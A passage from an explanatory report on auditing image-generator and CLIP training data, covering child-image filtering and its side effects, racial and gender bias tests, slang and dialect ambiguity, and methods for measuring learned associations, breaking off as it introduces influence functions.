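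Because models can combine concepts in this way, child-safety organisations recommend more than removing illegal images. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, a comment to the US standards agency NIST from Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, advises developers to leave pictures, videos and recordings of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Thorn drew up the advice with All Tech Is Human and a group of AI companies. According to Creţu and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow these recommendations. However, Creţu says in Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that many companies that support them don't disclose which measures they use or how well those measures work.

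A developer can follow the advice by removing either images of children or adult content from the training data. Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They found that filtering alone gave limited protection.

Removing pictures of children leaves behind captions that use words for children beside pictures of adults. In the LAION-Face sample, a perfect filter would remove all 67 flagged pictures that show a child and leave the 47 that don't, so the listed words would remain only in captions for pictures without a child. If the dataset still included adult sites, they would supply a larger share of the captions with these words than before, which could strengthen the link between youth and sexual content. This is a reason to remove the adult content instead, or to remove both.

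Captions on an adult site can't establish anyone's age, whether or not they include a word for youth. An auditor shouldn't open the pictures to find out, because US law restricts who may view child sexual abuse material, as Kale and colleagues explain. The law also forbids researchers to generate such material, even for a safety test. Developers can instead check files against hashes (digital fingerprints) of known illegal images from reporting centres such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Kale and colleagues recommend that developers work with those centres and with law enforcement on anything that requires access to the material itself.

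### Side effects of removing pictures of children

A filter that removes one concept also removes whatever appears with it. To measure this effect, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without filtering. The filter combined a model applied to the images with the 556-entry word list, and it removed about 27% of each dataset. Only about 7% of CC3M and 12% of LAION-Face show children, so roughly three quarters of the images removed from CC3M and three fifths of those removed from LAION-Face had no child in them.

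The researchers then generated 50 pictures each for "woman", "mother" and "playground" with every model. At least three raters judged each picture, and for "woman" and "mother" they also estimated the age of the oldest person shown. To find out whether false alarms had caused the changes, the researchers also trained models on data from a more precise filter. On LAION-Face, this filter reduced the false alarm rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, while recall fell only from 87.3% to 86.1%.

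| Filter | Change in rated age of "mother", CC3M | Change in rated age of "mother", LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 12.5 years older | 8.8 years older |
| Filter with fewer false alarms | 13.6 years older | 2.9 years older (not significant) |

In Koltermann's account, the unfiltered models often drew mothers with babies, and the filtered models left the babies out. The mothers' ages also changed, plausibly because women photographed with small children are usually younger than women photographed with grown-up children, so a filter that removes children removes more of the younger mothers. The effect follows the same rule as unequal marking, with the share of pictures removed replacing the marking rate. In an invented example, half the mothers are young, and the filter removes 80% of their pictures but only 40% of the others. The odds then fall from 1 to 0.20 / 0.60, or one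 third, so young mothers make up 25% of the remaining pictures. The rule holds for a dataset of any size. Creţu and colleagues therefore expect larger datasets to make child-related concepts easier to generate after filtering, but not to correct the change in how those concepts look.

Results from the more precise filter suggest that false alarms caused much of the age shift on LAION-Face. Some shift may remain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about one year younger to seven years older. On CC3M, the more precise filter left the age shift as large as before. It also made pictures of mothers look more often like paintings or other artwork, and it made playgrounds harder to recognise, which the original filter had not done significantly.

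On LAION-Face, playgrounds became much harder to recognise with either filter. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and children are the people most likely to appear in a playground, so either filter would leave few playground pictures. CC3M has many pictures without people, which may be why the original filter had less effect on that dataset.

For "woman", neither filter significantly changed the rated age on either dataset, although the study's introduction says young women became harder to generate for this word too. The original filter led to more artwork and fewer photographs of women on LAION-Face, but the more precise filter did not.

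All these comparisons rest on few training runs. Fifty pictures from one model can show how that model behaves, but another model trained on the same data might behave somewhat differently. Creţu and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the filtered and unfiltered models the same starting weights and, as far as possible, the same order of training pictures. The most reliable result is the large shift for "mother" on CC3M, which appeared with two different filters.

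A developer who filters by age should therefore check the ages of the adults who remain, both in the data and in the generated images. Checking only that fewer children appear would miss the change in mothers, and a general measure of image quality could miss it too. Creţu and colleagues used one such measure on four sets of test captions and found no significant change in most comparisons.

### Race and perceived age

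Age words may also apply unevenly to different groups. Adultification is the tendency to see Black girls as older and more mature than White girls of the same age. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) tested four image generators by requesting pictures of girls of the same stated ages and changing only their race. They collected six age estimates for each picture from a pool of 192 people.

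Meta's generator made Black girls look up to 2.2 years older than White girls, and Playground made them look up to 3.5 years older. Stable Diffusion and FLUX showed no consistent difference. The people who estimated the ages might see Black girls as older, but they rated pictures from all four generators, so this bias alone is unlikely to explain why the generators differed.

Castleman and Korolova don't trace the effect to captions. It could come from the choice of training pictures, the captions, or the companies' later adjustments to their models. To test the captions, an auditor could take pictures of Black and White girls who look the same age and compare how often each group's captions use "girl", "teenager" or "woman". Garcia and colleagues found that people often disagree about age, so several people would have to judge each girl's age, without seeing the caption.

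## Checking slang and words with several meanings

The word "girl" covers different ages on different websites, but some words change meaning completely. On a farm's website, "goat" means the animal. Among sports fans, it means the best athlete ever, from the initials of "greatest of all time", and in older American sports writing it meant the player blamed for a defeat. An auditor learns little from counting captions that contain "goat" until someone has identified which meaning each caption uses.

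### Why slang is harder than other ambiguous words

*MUCAR* (2025), a test of how models handle ambiguity, distinguishes polysemy, where a word's meanings are related, from homonymy, where they are unrelated and have different origins. "Crane" is polysemous because the machine is named after the bird, while "bat" is a homonym because the animal and the sports bat share a spelling by accident. This distinction matters little for captions, because the pictures differ in both cases.

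Dictionaries list both meanings of "crane", and most English speakers know them, but slang is less widely shared. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) defines slang as vocabulary that people avoid in formal writing, often used by a group to mark its identity or exclude outsiders. To understand a slang word, a reader may need to know who wrote it, where and when.

Sun and Xu (2022), in *Tracing Semantic Variation in Slang*, measured how much the meaning of slang depends on place. They used Green's Dictionary of Slang, which gives a region and a date for its quotations. Among slang words that occur in more than one region, about half of the 48,565 recorded meanings come from a single region. "Beast", for example, is often praise in the United States, but in Britain it often refers to a criminal. The true share of single-region meanings is probably lower, since each meaning has only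 about six quotations on average and the dictionary's editors may have missed some of the countries where it is used.

Communities within one country also use words differently. *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) compared 474 Reddit forums. "Python" is a programming language on a careers forum and a spacecraft on a gaming forum. "Ow" stands for a video game, a clothing brand or a film's opening weekend, depending on the forum.

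LAION doesn't record community, region or date. At most, the image's URL gives a hint, such as a country code or a folder named after the year of upload.

### Estimating the share of each sense

*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), a study of homonyms in image generators, found no public statistics on how often people use each sense of a word. An auditor therefore has to estimate those frequencies from the captions.

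Checking a word starts with listing its senses. Green's Dictionary of Slang is useful for older and regional slang, and communities often write glossaries for newcomers. Lucy and Bamman found glossaries for 57 of the forums they studied, with an average of 72 terms each. The list should also include people, characters and brands with the same name, plus a category for captions whose meaning is unclear.

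The auditor then draws a sample of captions from each kind of website. Lucy and Bamman took 80,000 comments from every forum, although the largest had more than 13 million, so that big forums wouldn't dominate the comparison. Equal samples work for captions as well, but the auditor has to weight the results by each source's real size, because the model trained on all of its captions. For a sense *k* of a word *w*, the estimated share is

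$$\hat{p}(k \mid w) = \sum_s p(s \mid w)\, \hat{p}(k \mid w, s)$$

where *p(s | w)* is again source *s*'s share of the captions with the word, and the last term is the share of that source's sample with sense *k*.

Two people independently label the sense of the word in each sampled caption. They can look at the picture when the caption is too short, except on sites where opening pictures carries a legal risk. Software can help with a larger sample. Lucy and Bamman used the language model BERT to turn each use of a word into a vector, then grouped similar vectors. In their tests, they formed the groups from 500 examples and matched the remaining examples to them. This method can miss rare slang, because a sense that makes up 0.1% of uses has only a 39% chance of appearing among 500 examples. It may also work less well on captions, which usually give less context than forum comments.

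Suppose 100,000 captions in a dataset contain "goat", and the auditor labels 200 from each of three sources. All the numbers are invented.

| Source | Captions with "goat" | Athlete | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One T-shirt platform | 70,000 | 95% | 5% |
| Farms, zoos, stock agencies and family blogs | 25,000 | 2% | 98% |
| Sports sites | 5,000 | 90% | 10% |

The share of captions that use "goat" for an athlete is

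$$0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.715$$

or 71.5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Without the T-shirt platform, it would be 16.7%. One company's product listings have outvoted the everyday meaning, and a model trained on them might answer the prompt "goat" with a printed shirt.

Repeated listings may explain much of this. If the platform has only 2,000 distinct captions, each repeated for 35 sizes and colours, and the other sources have no repeats, the athlete sense accounts for 21.6% of the distinct captions. The auditor should report both figures, because the gap between them shows how much removing duplicates could help.

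### Pictures that show two senses at once

An image generator may draw one sense of a word or combine several. Rassin and colleagues, who first described DALL-E 2 drawing two senses of a word at once, wrote 17 prompts and generated 12 pictures from each. By their counts, 164 of the 204 pictures (80%) showed both senses.

That figure doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose these to provoke the error. Without added context, only "bass" and "date" produced both senses. For most of the other words, the prompt had to hint at the less common meaning while still allowing the usual one. "A fan at a hot sports event" produced both a supporter and a cooling fan in all 12 pictures. Pictures rarely showed both senses when the prompt specified one, as in "fruit bat".

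White and Cotterell explain why an image generator can draw both meanings of a word. Translation programs and diffusion models both start from a mixture of meanings, but only a translation program has to pick one word for its output. To test this, they averaged the CLIP encodings of two unrelated words, such as "goat" and "crown", and gave the result to Stable Diffusion. Both things appeared in 41.5% of the pictures, counting only pairs for which the method had worked.

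Kaskov and colleagues measured how often doubling happens with one-word prompts. They gave 171 homonyms to 11 newer models, generated 50 pictures per word with each, and had crowd workers mark the senses they saw. Both senses appeared in 2.9% to 7.0% of the pictures, depending on the model, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The rate was far higher for a few words, reaching 59.5% for "heel". Some of these pictures may be sensible, since a photograph of someone in high heels can show both the shoe's heel and the foot's.

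More often, one sense dominated the pictures, and it wasn't always the everyday one. "Bill" produced a person or character named Bill in 69.1% of pictures, a banknote in 23.3%, and an invoice in 2.5%. "Stitch" produced the cartoon character in 63.6% and sewing in 18.0%. News sites and fan sites name people and characters in their captions, which could explain these results. The study didn't examine training captions, but an auditor could check by estimating how often each sense of "bill" and "stitch" appears in LAION.

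### Replacing one word with its dialect equivalent

Regional English allows a more controlled test, because many dialect words have an exact equivalent in standard American English. For *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) collected 1,126 words from dictionaries of five dialects, leaving out those that were derogatory or had no equivalent. A language model wrote short and long prompts around each standard word, and the researchers then swapped in the dialect word, changing "brand new sneakers" to "brand new kicks", for example. They kept a pair only if two speakers of the dialect agreed that both prompts meant the same thing and that the dialect version was not ambiguous, which left 2,100 pairs.

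The researchers generated pictures or videos from both versions with 17 models. They scored how well each result matched the standard prompt, using software whose scores closely followed human ratings. If *S* is the score for the standard version and *D* the score for the dialect version, the relative drop is

$$\text{drop} = \frac{S - D}{S}$$

Changing one word in a short prompt lowered image generators' scores by 18% to 33%. The worst video generator, Wan 2.1, lost 47%. Changing the grammar instead, as in "there ain't no food on the table", lowered the scores of the three models tested by less than 2%.

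Zhou and colleagues also looked for the dialect words in LAION-2B. For words with one meaning, such as "brinjal" (an eggplant in Indian English), they calculated how often captions use the dialect word instead of the standard one. For ambiguous words, such as "whip" (a car in African American English), they labelled captions by hand and calculated how often the word had its dialect meaning. The table lists these averages beside the results for Stable Diffusion XL, which has one text encoder trained on LAION.

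| Dialect | Captions with the dialect word instead of the standard one | Ambiguous words with their dialect meaning | Drop for Stable Diffusion XL, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 37% | 26% | 8% |
| African American | 9% | 3% | 23% |
| Singaporean | 7% | 0% | 22% |
| Indian | 3% | 0% | 39% |
| Chicano | 1% | 0% | 41% |

The drop is generally larger for dialects that are rarer in the captions. Five dialects are too few to prove that rarity causes the drop, and a word-by-word comparison would be stronger evidence. The drop also combines two kinds of failure, since a model may never have learned "brinjal", or it may know "whip" only as a lash.

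The zeros also don't prove that these words never appear in LAION in their dialect sense. A sample of 300 captions could miss a sense that accounts for up to about 1% of a word's captions, or 10,000 examples for a word with a million captions. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many captions they labelled per word.

Teaching a model a word's dialect meaning can make it worse at handling the standard meaning. When the researchers retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to treat each dialect prompt like its standard equivalent, the average dialect score rose from 57.8 to 78.0, but the score for prompts that used the same ambiguous words in their standard sense fell from 72.8 to 46.3. Adding examples of the standard sense and a penalty for changing how the encoder handles ordinary captions raised the standard-sense score to 71.2 and kept the dialect score at 77.7.

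### Adding slang to a word list

Adding a dialect word with one meaning, such as "brinjal", to the search list has almost no downside, unlike adding a word with several meanings. For British English, a search without such single-meaning words would miss more than a third of the relevant captions for an average pair.

Ambiguous slang finds more cases too, but it can flag many more innocent captions. Suppose that an auditor's search for cars returns 10,000 captions, of which 95% are about cars. "Whip" occurs in another 5,000, and 3% of those mean a car, the average rate for ambiguous African American English words in LAION. Adding it finds 150 more cars and 4,850 whips, riding crops and whipped desserts. The number of correct matches rises by 1.6%, while precision falls from 95% to

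$$\frac{9{,}500 + 150}{15{,}000} = 64\%$$

The same thing happens when a list of words for children grows to include ambiguous ones. If the list is for counting, the auditor can correct for false matches by labelling a sample. But a filter that deletes every match would also remove the 4,850 captions matched by mistake.

Averages across words are a poor guide to any single word, so the auditor should estimate how often each slang term has its intended meaning before adding it to the search. For example, "whip" can mean a car or a dessert. Searching for a phrase such as "driving his whip" would miss some captions about cars but match few about desserts. Publishing the count with and without the ambiguous terms lets readers see how much it depends on them.

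### Whether context or a better encoder settles the meaning

People usually resolve ambiguous words from the rest of the sentence, and context also helps models. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP could not distinguish the dog from the athlete given only the word "boxer", and that adding "a type of pet" to the labels improved its results on pictures of pets. In *DialectGen*, longer prompts reduced the drop for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 29% to 20%, which is still large given that dialect speakers had judged the prompts unambiguous.

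Image retrieval systems also tend to return pictures of a word's more common meanings. *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (Nilukshi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reviews systems that choose the right picture for an ambiguous word given a word or two of context. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct picture's position in the results. Extra training and definitions written by language models improved it by up to 6–8% over unadapted models, but a preference for common meanings remained.

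A language model can also expand the prompt before the generator receives it. When Kaskov and colleagues tried this with one generator, PixArt-α, the share of pictures showing two senses of the word fell only from 5.5% to 5.0%, according to human raters. The share showing none of the listed senses fell much further, from 29.7% to 10.7%. However, the language model received only the single word, with no context to indicate the intended sense. It could therefore expand "bass" into a description of a fish when the user meant the guitar.

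A second experiment did record the intended sense. It started from unambiguous Russian words that become ambiguous in English, such as the word for a romantic meeting, which translates as "date". Translating the prompts directly produced a picture of the wrong sense in 50% of cases, and expanding the Russian prompt before translating it reduced this to 22%. The test covered only 17 English words and one image generator.

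Expansion can fail when the language model misinterprets slang. In *DialectGen*, translating prompts into standard English with GPT-5 raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's dialect score from 57.8 to 64.6, well short of what retraining the encoder achieved. GPT-5 changed "matha", an Indian English word for a monastery, to "math". It also changed a student feeling "blur", which means confused in Singapore, to "a blurry guy".

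A larger text encoder doesn't necessarily help either. Wan 2.1 has a much larger one than the Stable Diffusion models, yet it had the biggest drop. Its encoder was trained on text in which the dialect words were even rarer than in LAION, so the extra size may not have helped much. The comparison is imperfect because Wan generates video and the researchers ran it with reduced settings to save time. OpenAI's gpt-image-1 did better than most, but still lost 19% with short prompts and 11% with long ones.

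Newer models still have trouble leaving out things that a sentence mentions only as a comparison. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*, tested five generators, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Grok Imagine, on 193 figurative sentences in four languages. If a sentence compares a sunset to wine, the picture should show a wine-red sky and no glass of wine. Only about a third of the pictures earned the top mark for leaving out the thing in the comparison, with 33.2% for GPT-Image-2 and 32.3% for DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022. Results improved when a language model first spelled out what to draw and what to use only as a comparison. This is indirect evidence about slang, since "wine" keeps its usual meaning in the sentence, but it shows that a model can draw the wrong thing even when it has learned what each word means.

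Image generators can usually draw either sense of an ambiguous word. *Follow the Flow* (2025) replaced the word's encoding with one for the meaning a user had specified, without changing the rest of the prompt. The picture then showed the chosen meaning in 95% of cases, as judged by another model. This method needs someone to specify the meaning, but an auditor checking a scraped caption often has to infer it from only the picture and the kind of website.

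## Testing what a trained model has learned

If most of the people in a dataset's "nurse" pictures are women, a model trained on it will probably link the word with women. Auditors have to test the model as well as count the data to confirm this, because training may weaken or exaggerate the link. For many models, nobody outside the company that trained them has the captions to count. Auditors can test CLIP by measuring which pictures score highest with a word, and an image generator by producing pictures and counting what they show.

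### Association tests

An association test measures whether CLIP places a text closer to one group of pictures than to another. For a text *c*, a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men, the result is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two average similarity scores. Dividing it by the standard deviation over all the pictures shows how large the gap is compared with the usual spread in scores. A positive *d* means the text is closer to the pictures of women. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

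In an invented example, "a photo of a nurse" scores 0.22, 0.25 and 0.28 with three pictures of women, and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.26 with three of men. The averages are 0.25 and 0.23, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.026, so *d* = 0.02 / 0.026 = 0.76. This is close to a large effect, but the man's picture scores higher in three of the nine possible pairs of a woman and a man.

The choice of pictures can also produce an effect. If more of the women are pictured indoors, "nurse" may match the rooms rather than the women. The women's pictures may also score higher with any text about people. The auditor can check for this by running the same test with "a photo of a person". If that gives a *d* of 0.7, very little of the 0.76 is specific to nurses.

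Many tests deal with this problem by using two sets of texts, *A* and *B*. For each picture *w*, the auditor calculates

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and then compares the average *s* of the two groups, again dividing by the standard deviation. A general preference for one group's pictures cancels out, but the result becomes harder to interpret.

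In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models on Google Images pictures of male and female scientists, doctors and executives, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. They measured whether the models matched sexual descriptions, relative to descriptions of the profession, more closely to the women than to the men. The effect was significant in eight models for executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists, with effect sizes (*d*) as high as 1.20.

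Suppose a sexual description scores 0.18 with both groups, while a description of the job scores 0.28 with the men and 0.25 with the women. Then *s* is −0.10 for men and −0.07 for women, which looks like a closer tie between women and sex, although the whole difference comes from a weaker tie between women and the job. Both would be biases, but removing pornography from the training data would be the wrong fix for a weaker tie to the job. An auditor should report the four averages along with *d*.

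### What 131 CLIP models have in common

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). The tests measured whether a model associates one group more closely than another with pleasant words or pictures. In 79% of the 3,406 results, the direction of the association matched what psychologists have found in people.

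The training dataset predicted how strong the effects were, while the model's design, parameter count and dataset size had no significant influence. Effects were weaker for models trained on Conceptual 12M than on LAION, and strongest for a group of datasets whose builders used a neural network to select good image-text pairs. Ghate and colleagues suggest that replacing names with a "person" marker may have reduced bias in Conceptual 12M.

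Models trained on Conceptual 12M may show weaker associations partly because they learned less about everything. The analysis pooled tests of race, gender and age with tests of whether flowers are more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. Strong effects in the flower and instrument tests are arguably correct, and they were larger in models that performed better on ordinary recognition tasks (correlations of 0.44 to 0.82). Analyzing the tests about people separately would help settle this.

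The age tests gave opposite results for images and text. CLIP's image vectors linked pleasantness more closely with older people, and its text vectors linked it more closely with younger people. The text tests partly use first names to stand for age, and names typical of older people may be rare in captions. If so, the test would measure the model's familiarity with a name. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) also found different biases in the two kinds of vector. The image vectors linked gender with careers, while the text vectors linked gender with science and also showed racial bias. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use only CLIP's text encoder to process a prompt, so tests of CLIP's image vectors are a poor guide to the images those versions generate.

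### Searching a collection of faces

Another way to test CLIP is to use it as a search engine. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words in nine categories such as occupation, health and religion. They put each word into a short caption and retrieved the 100 closest faces from FairFace, whose photographs are roughly balanced by race and gender. If race and gender made no difference, the results would be balanced too. To measure balance, they used normalised entropy:

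$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{g=1}^{K} p_g \log p_g$$

where *K* is the number of groups and *p_g* is group *g*'s share of the 100 faces. An even split gives 1, and a single group gives 0. If 80 of the faces are women and 20 are men, *H* is 0.72. It is also 0.72 for 80 men and 20 women, so the auditor has to report the shares as well.

The study tested four versions of CLIP, and occupations showed by far the most gender bias. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces returned by OpenCLIP, one of the four versions, were Indian women. Hamidieh and colleagues also examined LAION-400M captions containing both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 69% of those with "nurse" and 26% of those with "CEO". This fits the test results, although OpenCLIP was trained on a larger dataset, LAION-2B.

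The 100 closest faces are only about the top 0.1% of the collection, and small differences between groups look much larger at the extremes. Suppose that women and men are equally common and their scores for a word follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart. The higher-scoring group then makes up 60% of the top half of the results but 85% of the top 0.1%. The 85% figure suits a search engine that shows only a few results, while the 60% figure gives a better idea of the overall association.

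A search also returns 100 faces even when the word fits none of them, and a ranked list of words always has one at the top, however poorly it fits. The study lists "populist" as the political word closest to Black faces, but its score was −0.07, meaning it fitted other faces slightly better. No face is a correct match for a word such as "terrorist", so any strong preference is evidence of a learned association. "Terrorist" scored above 1 for Middle Eastern faces.

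One of the four models was a version of CLIP that its developers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. It had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues treat the racial bias as a side effect of the adjustment, but the adjusted model and the original CLIP it was compared with have different image encoders, so some of the difference in racial bias may predate the adjustment.

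### Generation tests

To test an image generator, an auditor gives it a prompt that doesn't mention the attribute of interest, produces many pictures and counts how often the attribute appears. If a share *p* of *n* pictures shows it, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 pictures and an even split, the margin is 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is 3.

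A result is positive if the share differs from a comparison figure by more than this margin. The auditor should choose that figure in advance. It could be the share for "a person", the share in the actual workforce, or the share in training pictures with similar captions, as in the amplification measure. Using several prompts guards against results that depend on one wording.

The auditor also has to decide which pictures to leave out. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tested Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with thousands of prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". It kept only pictures that showed exactly one person with a recognisable gender, and generated up to 500 pictures per prompt to get 100 that qualified. This makes counting easier, but the discarded pictures might differ from the ones kept. If a generator tends to draw male sailors in crews and female sailors alone, the remaining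 pictures will show too many women. Reporting how many pictures were discarded for each prompt would help readers spot such cases.

People can rate features that software judges poorly. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, whose developer says it was trained only on images marked as safe for work. The prompts described men, women and non-binary people with traits that a language model had classed as positive, negative or neutral. Sixty social media users in Britain rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people rating each one.

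Raters assigned 86.5% of the people in the generated images to the three lighter categories of a six-step skin scale, and 74% to the 18 to 34 age range. They agreed with each other fairly well on both questions. But some prompts asked for features such as blue eyes, which make light skin more likely, so 86.5% may be too high for prompts that mention no features.

The study also reports that 22% of the pictures contained explicit content, meaning that raters scored them 4 or higher on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Some of those ratings may refer to revealing clothes. Even so, training on images marked as safe didn't prevent sexualised pictures.

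The claim by Dinkar and colleagues that "ugly" traits lead to more sexualised pictures is doubtful, because they appear to have read the differences between groups the wrong way round. Their statistical software, statsmodels, subtracts the first group's average from the second's. On their reading, describing a woman positively made her look more exaggeratedly ugly, which they found surprising. Reversing the signs would remove that puzzle but also reverse the finding about sexualised pictures. The overall shares for skin tone and age would stay the same.

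Outsiders can't inspect the weights of a closed generator such as GPT-Image-2, so generation tests are their main option. If the company's software rewrites prompts, the test measures the rewriting and the image model together.

### How well dataset counts predict a model's associations

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used both kinds of test to find out how much of a model's gender bias could be predicted from its data. Girrbach and colleagues took several thousand words for people, such as "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that occurred at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they selected the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these pictures that showed women.

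They then calculated *d* for each word in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and counted the women in the pictures from Stable Diffusion. They fitted a straight line to the data and model results and calculated *R²*, the share of the variation between words that the line explains.

For one CLIP model, *R²* was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which of three image collections supplied the test pictures, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M itself. Eleven other CLIP models showed similar trends. *R²* was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised *R²* by only one to three percentage points. The So-B-IT words gave lower values, probably because many of them are adjectives that also describe things other than people in captions.

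These results are strong for a simple count, so an auditor who knows how often women appear beside each word can make a good guess about which words the model will link with women. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't White.

*R²* doesn't measure whether a model exaggerates the imbalances in its data. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three words, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the generated ones. A straight line fits these numbers perfectly, so *R²* is 1, although the model has tripled the distance from an even split for two of the words. An *R²* of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of the bias came from the data and 36% from the model.

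Part of the unexplained variation probably comes from the method. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B and uses a text encoder that OpenAI trained on other captions, while the counts come from LAION-400M. The counts also include captions that state a person's gender, but the test prompts don't mention gender. As with the amplification measure, counting only captions without gender words might give a better comparison.

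The study also can't separate the effect of captions from that of pictures. Two datasets could each contain 100 pictures of nurses. In the first, 90 of the nurses are women, and every caption says "nurse". In the second, half are women, but the captions use "nurse" for 45 of the women and only 5 of the men, and "hospital worker" for everyone else. In both datasets, women make up 90% of the people captioned "nurse", so the count predicts the same bias, but better captions would correct only the second. To isolate the effect of captions, researchers have to train models on the same pictures with different captions.

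### When CLIP matches the wrong thing

A high score shows that a text and a picture match, but not which part of the picture produced the score. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, put photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side and asked several models to choose the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP was right 93% of the time when the picture showed a single object, but when it showed two, CLIP nearly always gave the colour of the object it hadn't been asked about.

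| Model | Correct colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP, matching pictures and texts as CLIP does | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| BLIP, writing captions | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| OFA, trained only to produce text word by word | 85.5% | 7.8% |

Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats a picture and a text as unordered collections of concepts. If a picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, the word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon. Adding "purple" also accounts for some of the eggplant, so "purple lemon" matches the whole picture better than "yellow lemon". In pictures with unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant, neither colour suggests the other object. For these pictures, CLIP chose the correct colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time.

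The natural-colour test can also make a model look better than it is. A model that ignored the picture and gave each object its usual colour, such as yellow for a lemon, would get a perfect score. When the researchers added a layer to CLIP and trained it to answer questions about pictures, it confused natural colours much less often. But with unnatural colours, about 71% of its answers were colours that neither object had. The model had apparently learned which colours objects usually have. OFA's good result should also be checked with unnatural colours.

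This bias matters for tests on people, because a picture of a wheelchair user in a hospital may match a medical text because of the bed. Pictures of one person against a plain background reduce the problem, though clothes can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used standardised photographs of ten white women, each showing several emotions, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. In seven of the nine CLIP models, texts that named anger, compared with texts that left it out, fitted the shirt pictures better than the bra pictures. The same was true for sadness in five models. A captioning program built on CLIP also used words for emotions less than half as often when the women wore bras.

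Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as sexual objectification, in which people see a woman as a body and overlook her feelings. The photographs support a narrower conclusion, that CLIP gives less weight to a woman's expression when she is partly undressed. The photographs show only women, so they can't establish whether CLIP would do the same with shirtless men. They also don't rule out that any striking feature, such as a large hat, would reduce that weight as much. An auditor could add both comparisons.

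### Attention maps and learned features

Some methods examine a model's calculations directly. As an image generator removes noise, its network gives each word of the prompt a weight at each place in the picture. An attention map shows the weights for one word. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) found that in pictures of "a howling wolf", "howling" had high weights at the wolf's mouth and also at the moon, which the prompt didn't mention. "Dragon" had high weights at flames.

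A positive result is a high weight at something the prompt doesn't name, such as a high weight for "howling" at a moon. This suggests an entanglement, but the moon might have appeared without the word. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so the vector for "howling" contains some information about "wolf". A better test is to generate pictures with and without "howling", using the same starting noise, and count the moons. Huberman and colleagues give examples but don't measure how often the pattern occurs.

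They also changed the prompt during generation. "A howling wolf and a flying bat at midday" produced a night scene because darkness and a moon had been fixed in the first steps. When they began with a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat later, the scene stayed in daylight. This is only one example, but it shows that changing the words changes the picture, which a map can't show.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in a model's vectors. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input. A sparse one uses only a few of its many internal features at a time, so each feature tends to represent a recurring theme. Girrbach and colleagues used 24 sparse autoencoders to find the topics in their computer-written descriptions of people.

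That analysis covered only descriptions, so it doesn't directly show what CLIP or Stable Diffusion learned. An auditor could train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's own vectors and look for a feature that responds to both "nurse" and pictures of costumes. The usual mistake is to trust the feature's label, which someone assigns after looking at a few examples. Even an accurately labelled feature may have no effect on the model's output, so the auditor has to turn the feature down and see whether the output changes.

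### Tracing a concept to training pictures

If a generator draws nurses in costume, the auditor will want to know which training pictures taught it to. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, estimate this with a variant of a statistical tool called an influence function:

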